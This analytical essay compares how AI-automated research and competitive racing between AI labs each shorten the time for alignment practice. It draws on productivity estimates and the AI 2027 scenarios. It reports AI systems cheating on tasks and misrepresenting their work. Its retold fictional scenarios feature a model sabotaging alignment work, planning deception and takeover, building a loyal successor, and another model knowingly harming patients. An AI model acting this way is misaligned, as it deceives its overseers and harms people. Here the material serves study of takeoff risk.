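AI may become excellent at writing code well before it can choose which research to pursue. The tasks it can't do would then slow down the rest of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that the simpler equation combines. Efficiency is how much research an AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

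If AI can do half the tasks and the company has unlimited compute, people can concentrate on the other half, but total research output still has a ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, this ceiling is (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the people could produce alone, where s is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. With his σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about six times that amount when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

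Capability alone isn't enough either. If the AIs can do as much work in total as the human staff, teaching them more tasks spreads the same labour more thinly, and total output can't rise above twice what the people produce alone. Tadepalli finds that for a lasting explosion, efficiency and capability must each improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and a surplus of one can't make up for too little of the other.

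The way around hard tasks is therefore to keep automating more of them, fast enough that the ceiling rises ahead of the AI workforce. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every task. But people who do the remaining tasks see how the AI works and where it goes wrong, and they see less of this as more tasks are automated. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

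### Long training runs

A large training run can last three months or more, and the new model can't help with research until the run is over. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson proposes reducing this delay by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A company that needs half as much compute to train an equally good model can train it in half the time, provided it can spread the work across its chips.

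On Davidson's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, the company needs a sixth doubling and uses all of it to speed up training. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer.

This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. If the main run still took 100 days when AI took over the research, retraining would roughly triple the length of the explosion in Davidson's spreadsheet model, from about 5 months to 16 in one case. With plausible inputs, the explosion would then be unlikely to finish within ten months. If the main run took 30 days at the start, retraining would only about double the length. A company could avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model, but it is unclear how much progress it could make that way.

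Of the things that slow AI progress, long training runs most directly give researchers time to practice on weaker models. While a company spends three months training a successor, its researchers have three months to work with the current model, and shorter runs would give them less. A developer that wanted more practice could keep its runs long and make each model only slightly better than the last, but it would give up much of the speed that made automating the research attractive.

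## Whether the feedback loop is already speeding up progress

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI help makes a company's progress 50% faster, and the company then stops adding staff and chips. Improvements in its models might speed up progress further, or new ideas might become so hard to find that progress slows again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the first outcome self-sustaining acceleration. It estimates how much AI would have to help to produce that outcome, and roughly how much it helps now.

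### A threshold of 15%

Their test follows one improvement round the loop. Better software produces a more capable model, the model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces better software. Research effort here includes AI labour and compute for experiments as well as human staff. The loop accelerates by itself if

r × 6.5 × x > 1.

The first term is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores across many models rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software raises scores as much as extra compute does.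 The unknown x is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold increase works out to a compound productivity gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than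 nine times as productive.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, one doubling of software leads to a little over half of another doubling, which leads to a little over half of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. A company that keeps hiring people and buying chips would eventually get more than twice as much software progress from them as it would without the loop, but progress would slow if it stopped adding them.

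The fourfold gain is the least reliable number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate x, because research also needs compute, and faster engineers do not provide more of it. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to judge this sort of thing accurately.

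These problems suggest that the true average is below 9%, but the current figure could still be well above it. If each of the first eight points had added 3% to productivity and each of the last eight 15%, the total gain would still be a little under fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues expect x to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

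The value of r is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the threshold moves, using fivefold growth in research effort as an illustration.

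| Software improves each year | Research effort grows each year | r | Threshold for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% |

The 9% estimate is above one of these thresholds and below the other three, so the loop probably can't yet sustain its own acceleration. But a plausible change to a single input would reverse that conclusion.

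### When only some abilities speed up

The calculation treats capability as one number, which may be a mistake that matters for practice. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are all the loop requires, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a change to an algorithm worked. AI might also improve faster at much of mathematics and programming, while its progress on messier kinds of work stays at roughly the old pace.

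AI could then pass through several levels of research skill in months, while taking years to pass through levels of other skills. Researchers would have plenty of time to learn from systems that were, say, mediocre at persuading people, but very little time to learn from each new level of AI researcher. Hacking would probably improve quickly too, because a program can often check whether an attack succeeded.

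The feedback loop might speed up capabilities research more than the alignment research that has to keep up with it. Researchers can measure whether a training method is faster, but checking whether a model has hidden aims is much harder. However, Chan and colleagues note that AI systems working by themselves have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem.

Some accelerations would also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, and improving it further can never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress jumps, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Researchers would have less time to learn from weaker systems during the spurt,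 but might regain some of it during the stall.

Counting on broad abilities to keep improving slowly would be risky. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI good only at narrow optimisation might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could very quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Estimates of r from the past

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have tried to estimate r by comparing past software improvements in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the number of people publishing papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

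Chan and colleagues use the averages in an illustrative calculation, in which each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That speed depends heavily on a, the benefit of extra parallel labour. The averages put a at 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Davidson and Houlden's forecast used values between 0.15 and 0.6. With a at 0.3 and the same r, each doubling would take about 94% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times as fast only after around 40 doublings, which would take about six years even if software could improve that far. An r above 1 is therefore weak evidence for a takeoff that lasts only months.

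The data are also flawed, because counts of papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from another. Today's language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers, r came out close to 1. They also estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If compute stopped growing and extra labour could only partly make up for it, r would fall to a third of its value, and estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6.

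They want experiments because compute, data and the number of researchers all grew together in the historical record, so more statistics on that record can't show which of them produced the progress. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams and measure how much the teams with less compute still discovered. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, though this is expensive because checking an algorithm at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run.

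### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for an answer in companies' past purchases. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so the companies' response should show how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

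In the first version of their analysis, research depends on staff and on the total amount of research compute. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58% more research compute per employee. This figure is the elasticity of substitution, and a value above 1 means that labour and compute replace each other easily. With an elasticity this high, a huge AI workforce could make good progress with a fixed stock of chips, and the loop would accelerate if r was high enough.

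In the second version, research depends on staff and on the number of experiments a company can run on models close to the size of its best one. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimate is now −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a negative value makes no sense in the model. If the value is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and the feedback loop fades.

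| What research needs besides staff | Estimated elasticity | Result with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of any kind | 2.58 | Acceleration is possible |
| Experiments near frontier size | −0.10 (in effect, zero) | The loop dies out |

Neither version deserves much confidence. The first has better data, but taking the size of frontier models into account reversed its result, which should not have happened if it were correct. The second is flawed because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the variables the analysis studies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments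 and 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The underlying disagreement between the two versions is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

### How much of the research AI does

Companies have begun to publish figures on automated research, and these are rising fast. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

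Each company's overall pace may rise by much less. Suppose the 26% at Anthropic is a share of working time, and AI now does that work instantly. People still have to do the other 74%, so the whole job gets done only about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of their work and tries things that nobody would have had time for, or smaller, if the automated work was never what held research up.

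OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they give them more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. As researchers grow more confident, they may also give agents harder tasks, which would lower it. Success also varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. If a new model needs both kinds of work, the coding tasks will limit how quickly it can be developed.

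*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had given a similar warning two months earlier. It reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, and that each experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. Its compute had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents. People had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

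Experts disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when AI makes staff more productive. After its engineers reported the fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that progress would not double until AI helped staff roughly ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too high, and that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. By Redwood's estimate, a fourfold gain means that progress has already sped up considerably, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies that the feedback loop has hardly begun.

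### Research without a quick check

Results on whole research projects are more mixed than success rates on separate tasks. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found weaknesses in both execution and taste, the ability to come up with ideas worth pursuing.

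AI systems can fail to execute even fairly routine work. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so somebody has to check a result before building on it. Checking takes little effort when a quick test is enough, and much more when the question is open-ended.

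Agents also tend to run out of ideas. METR measured how much they could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, and at what cost. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find very little more. If the same holds for frontier models, running a million copies of an AI researcher would help much less than making each copy better.

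The benchmarks on which AI does best may overstate its ability to speed up frontier research. METR (2026) points out that problems in AI research benchmarks often don't resemble frontier work, so agents might solve textbook problems well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model-building that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which are hard to check. Choosing what to research may be even harder to check, because a poor choice can take months to recognize.

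AI may be getting better at such choices, though. Anthropic has compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme, but sceptics expected AI to lack this kind of judgement.

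### Whether the frontier has left its trend

If the loop were having a large effect, models should be improving faster than before. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it in November 2026. That was five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier, a gain that would have taken more than four months at the earlier trend of 14 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so more than one company reached the new level.

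A comparison over a longer period gives a smaller speed-up. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 in November 2025, which makes the rise over the following year about 20 points, or 1.4 times the trend. Gemini 3 Pro's score could plausibly be anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true rise could be as little as 16 points, barely above the trend.

Even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that AI research assistants caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before they answer. AI can't have been responsible for much of that acceleration, because even in January 2025 it wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code. A new training method can therefore speed up progress as much as anything that has happened since.

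More computing power could do the same. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026 and scored about eight points above a model Anthropic had released two months before. On Anthropic's own version of the index, growth went from about 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the change began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimate of the new rate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it depends too much on a single jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

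METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence against that explanation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica reports, they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

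Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. The finding on training compute also leaves open how much is due to the extra compute companies now use for experiments and running agents. If agents are effective mainly because Anthropic keeps giving them more chips, the speed-up could fade when the company runs short of chips, as a loop below the 15% threshold would.

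The size of the acceleration also depends on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main statistical estimate, which is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, close to the rise in Epoch's index over the past year. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its progress since then look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

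Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the report that the true figure might exceed two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

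Progress may have sped up mostly in narrow areas. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that centre on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem without outside tools. Companies have not trained their models for that setting in the same way. However, there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about well-specified tasks. If the doubling in speed applies only to those tasks, models would now take about six months instead of twelve to cross a 14-point band of programming ability, but their less easily tested abilities might be improving no faster than in 2025.

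## Which cause does more, and how each drives the other

No frontier developer today has only one of the two causes at work, but invented numbers can still show what a comparison involves. Suppose the 14-point band would take 12 months with neither cause, racing makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and the feedback loop makes it three times as fast. If the two effects multiply, the band lasts this long:

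| | No feedback loop | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| No racing | 12 months | 4 months |
| Racing | 8 months | 2.7 months |

When both the race and the loop are present, ending only the race would restore 1.3 months, and ending only the loop would restore 5.3 months. If a company trained a new system every three months in every case, at most one system would fall within the band with both causes present, one or two without the race, and two or three without the loop.

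### Why the order matters

Together the two causes shorten the band by 9.3 months, but each one's share depends on which ends first. Ending the race adds 1.3 months if it happens first and four if the loop has already ended. Ending the loop adds 5.3 months if it happens first and eight if the race has already ended. Ending the race lengthens the band by half in either case, so it adds more when the band is already eight months long than when it is 2.7.

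The loop accounts for more of the missing months in either order here because its factor is much larger. With closer factors, the order can change which cause accounts for more. If racing doubled the pace instead, the band would last two months with both causes at work. Ending the race would restore two of the ten missing months if it happened before the loop ended, and six if it happened after. Two people could then use the same table and disagree about which cause does more. For someone deciding what to do next, what matters is how many months ending each cause would restore while the other is still at work.

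The table's factors are doubtful. Gan's model of three competing labs implies a racing factor of about three, because takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs compete for the prize and 55 months when they don't. If both factors were three, the two causes would have equal effects. METR's figures for Anthropic suggest that the loop's factor is still below two. The table therefore describes a stronger loop than today's and milder racing than Gan assumes.

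It also assumes that racing affects only the speed of development, although a developer without rivals might stop to study its systems. A two-week pause lengthens the band by two weeks, however fast AI would otherwise have improved. Suppose the loop runs at triple speed, a new system appears every month, and a developer with no rivals pauses for two weeks to study each of four systems. The band then lasts about six months instead of four, and ending the race restores more than three months instead of 1.3.

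### How racing strengthens the loop

The assumption so far that the two causes are independent is unrealistic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that can help with AI research because it wants to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent. Automating more of its research lets OpenBrain move faster, so it uses each new model for its own research before releasing it to anyone else.

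A company without rivals would still want faster research, if only to reach profitable products sooner. But it could study a new model for a few weeks before using it to help build the next one, and it could leave more of its chips to customers. Suppose these changes cut the loop's factor from 3 to 1.5, so that some of the loop's speed was an effect of racing. Ending the race would then lengthen the band to eight months, rather than to four. This would restore 5.3 months, as much as ending the loop did when the causes were independent.

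Rivalry can also affect what kind of AI does the research. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the same story, a company called Elaris Labs at first keeps its models reasoning in readable text because it finds misbehaviour easier to catch that way. Its competitors switch to neuralese, a form of reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read, and their research speeds up. Elaris falls behind and eventually switches too, after new tools for examining a model's internals lead it to believe the result is safe. The switch speeds up its AI research, but its researchers lose an easy way to learn from each system.

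Ending a race doesn't always weaken the loop, though, because a company that absorbed its rivals would also get their chips. In *AI 2027* the US government arranges such a merger, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. At that rate, 2.5 times as much would make it about 1.5 times as fast. A merger that ended all racing in the first table would therefore leave the band at about 2.6 months, slightly shorter than before.

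Unused software improvements could have a similar effect. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the stock of them as the main influence on takeoff speed. If less racing let that stock build up, the loop might run faster once it started.

### How the loop raises the stakes of the race

Acceleration makes a head start more valuable. Ord points out that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress tripled from its trend speed, a four-month lead would equal 14 points instead of 4.7, and the leader would be leaving the band as its rival entered it.

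Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, compares AI to two weapons in his earlier essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. When the United States developed stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes. When it developed nuclear bombs, they had nothing similar. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, unless AI improves itself so rapidly past some threshold that a country six months behind could become hopelessly outclassed overnight.

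He adds that a takeoff this sudden would give nobody the chance to debug AI at one level before it reached the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it. He complains that people are inconsistent when they dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology but refuse any delay because of the race. His argument applies most clearly to an overnight takeoff. In a year-long takeoff, being first might still be decisive, and the leader would have some time to debug.

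In Gan's formula, labs hurry more when a head start is more valuable. At the formula's baseline, a competing lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.25%. If acceleration doubled the effect of arriving early on a lab's odds of winning, the month would have to reduce the danger by at least 15.75%. Labs would then reject some delays they would have accepted before, even though nothing about their rivals had changed.

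The loop may also make the race harder to stop. *Takes on takeoff* lists several drawbacks of a sudden jump in capabilities, including less time between a warning and a catastrophe and more difficulty coordinating a slowdown. But a fast loop could frighten rivals into an agreement they would otherwise have refused, if they noticed it in time.

### What acceleration does to a lead

Kokotajlo once argued that even in a fairly gradual takeoff, a company or country might gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), enough of a lead to take over the world, if it started between four months and three years ahead and kept that lead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake he later found in this argument, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everybody discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same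 number of years ahead.

He imagines two identical cars speeding up on the slip road to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. If most of their acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little, so the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use.

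The table applies this to a leader that starts four months ahead. Progress begins at 14 points a year and later triples. The last column shows how long the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

| | Capability gap | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speeds up | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| Each speeds up on reaching the same level | 14 points | 4 months |
| Both speed up on the same day | 4.7 points | 1.3 months |
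| Only the leader has sped up, three months ago | 11.7 points | 10 months |

If each company relies on its own AI researchers and keeps their discoveries secret, the second row fits best. If new methods leak or companies publish them, the third row fits better. Automation could move the industry from the third row towards the second, because AI working inside one company would make more of the discoveries, though spies could move it back by stealing a model.

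A large capability gap and a long lead are useful for different things. A commenter suggested that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Practice depends on the lead in time, because a three-week study takes three weeks whatever the gap in capability. In the second row, acceleration makes the lead three times as large for winning but no better for practice.

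A leader also has to decide when to use its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead. The roadmap recommends waiting until AI can automate AI research and safety research, then pausing there for most of the lead. AI assistance is most productive at that point, and researchers have more powerful systems to study.

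Suppose 100 alignment researchers have a four-month lead. If they use it early, while AI raises their output by half, they get the equivalent of 600 researcher-months. If they wait until AI triples their output, they get 1,200. But if the lead has shrunk to 1.3 months by then, as in the third row of the table, they get about 400. Waiting produces more work only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor than their monthly output grows.

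The roadmap allows for some exceptions. A company with a large lead can pause both early and late. When a rival's progress comes mostly from stolen models, a company that slows down early loses little of its lead, because the rival slows down too. A company might also have to pause early if it could no longer control its AI. However, the roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan.

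### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues is a useful test case because it has two endings. By September 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tests of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover.

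A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is only circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. Algorithmic progress is fifty times faster than it used to be, so two months now bring more progress than eight years did at the old pace. Each ending follows from a 6–4 vote.

In the first ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes quick changes that remove the warning signs but leave the misalignment, and Agent-4 designs a successor that will serve Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

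In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. OpenBrain then trains a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but the researchers can see how. They train many more misaligned models, reading their reasoning and changing the training method, until they produce an aligned one in January 2028.

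The feedback loop runs in both endings. Safer-1 still makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and a later model makes it 200 times as fast by February. OpenBrain has superintelligence in April, six months after the vote to slow down. The endings differ mainly in what the company does with its two-month lead. In the first, it extends the lead to three months. In the second, it has used up the lead by December, but it has had several rounds of practice with systems that people could still understand and switch off.

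Competition limits the time available even in the second ending. OpenBrain moves ahead again only because the government has given it other companies' chips. When superintelligence arrives, some of the researchers beg for more time and don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. DeepCent, in a worse position, suspects its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further back, so it settles for a quick alignment method that fails.

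The story gives a coherent example in which the loop leaves little time and racing determines whether anybody uses it. It is not evidence that a two-month lead would be enough, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write a more hopeful second branch and chose to make the new training method work. If alignment needed ten months of practice instead of three, the second ending could be as bad as the first.

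AI Futures Project's variation reduces the lead to one month and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors. One of them, NeuroMorph, has to withdraw a model that knowingly made a software change that killed four hospital patients. The company raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9% and retrains the model. It can't rule out that the misalignment is still there but harder to see, yet it deploys the new version anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. This makes a smaller lead look worse for learning from weaker systems. But the variation also changes other things, including how Agent-4 reacts to the threat of a shutdown, so comparing the two stories can't isolate the effect of closer rivals.

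### What people in the debate think

Few authors say which cause does more, so their views usually have to be inferred. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo estimated that American companies led China by around six months. He thought getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year, but stressed how uncertain this was. If the lead stayed the same, an American leader with no closer rival could extend that period by up to six months on its own, and by more only if China also slowed down. This suggests that once the leader had used up its six months, racing would limit practice with weaker systems more than fast takeoff would, although Kokotajlo doesn't put it that way.

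*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports his view that alignment can probably be solved with enough time, but that the current path won't provide it. He blames the speed of the whole process, to which racing and automation both contribute.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the time for safety work under different levels of political will. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months, the length of its lead, whereas strong international cooperation might provide ten years. The difference comes from restraining the loop as well as ending the race, because the cooperative plan also includes a slow, controlled takeoff.

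In his earlier essay, Alexander was sceptical of runaway self-improvement because AI research often runs short of compute. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), he thought an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could take the world from roughly normal to the rule of a superintelligence in a year or two. The plan he describes begins when the US government realises that it has no control over events while the race continues. He seems to regard runaway self-improvement as the main danger and racing as the main obstacle to addressing it.

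Karnofsky is less convinced that fast progress will take away the chance to practise. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, he finds it plausible that AI will become very powerful before people have any aligned systems at roughly human level, but he has seen no reason to put the probability above 50%. He also accepts that there could be only months between human-level AI and far more capable AI, so he must think that a takeoff of a few months could still leave room for useful practice. What developers do with those months would then matter more, and therefore so would how closely their rivals are following.

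The AI Futures Project writes that the course of its four-company story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on timelines, by which it means the year very capable AI arrives. The remark therefore doesn't rank takeoff speed against competition.

### Before and after AI does the research

Which cause does more may change as AI improves. Suppose AI can do only some of the research in the lower half of the band but nearly all of it in the upper half, and that each half would take six months without either cause. Suppose also that racing makes progress 1.5 times as fast throughout, while the loop makes it 1.2 times as fast in the lower half and 5 times as fast in the upper half.

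| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes at work | 3.3 months | 0.8 months |
| Race ended | 5 months | 1.2 months |
| Loop ended | 4 months | 4 months |

In the lower half, ending the race restores 1.7 months and ending the loop restores 0.7. In the upper half, ending the race restores less than two weeks, while ending the loop restores more than three months. On these numbers, racing takes away more time before AI has taken over the research, and the loop takes away more afterwards.

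Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so racing might remain the larger cause for about two more years. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, in which case fast takeoff would become the larger cause much sooner. Anthropic may also be closer to that point than its rivals, if METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration.

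This division by phase is a better description than a single ranking, but it can mislead in two ways. Months in the upper half are probably more valuable, so the loop could do more harm overall even if racing took away more months. Racing in the lower half also shapes the upper half, because it affects how many chips companies have bought by then, how small the leads are, and how well researchers understand the AI that is about to take over their work.

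Racing also matters in the upper half because it may determine whether any developer stops, though the loop has the greater effect on speed after automation. With both causes at work, AI passes through the upper half in about 24 days. A developer that was able to stop for one month would more than double that time, gaining far more than it would by giving up the haste that racing adds to its ordinary work.

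### How to tell the causes apart

The clearest sign of the loop would be that each new level of capability took less time to reach than the last while a company's staff, compute and distance from its rivals stayed the same, but companies keep hiring and buying chips. A company could run a cleaner test by withholding its newest agents from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their discoveries with those of the other teams.

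The effect of racing should be easiest to see when a rival's position changes suddenly. Suppose a competitor announces a strong model, and within weeks another company moves up its own release and shortens its safety tests. If that company's AI agents are no better than before, the feedback loop behind fast takeoff can't explain the change. If a close rival dropped out and the leader kept going at the same speed, racing would look less important, at least for that leader.

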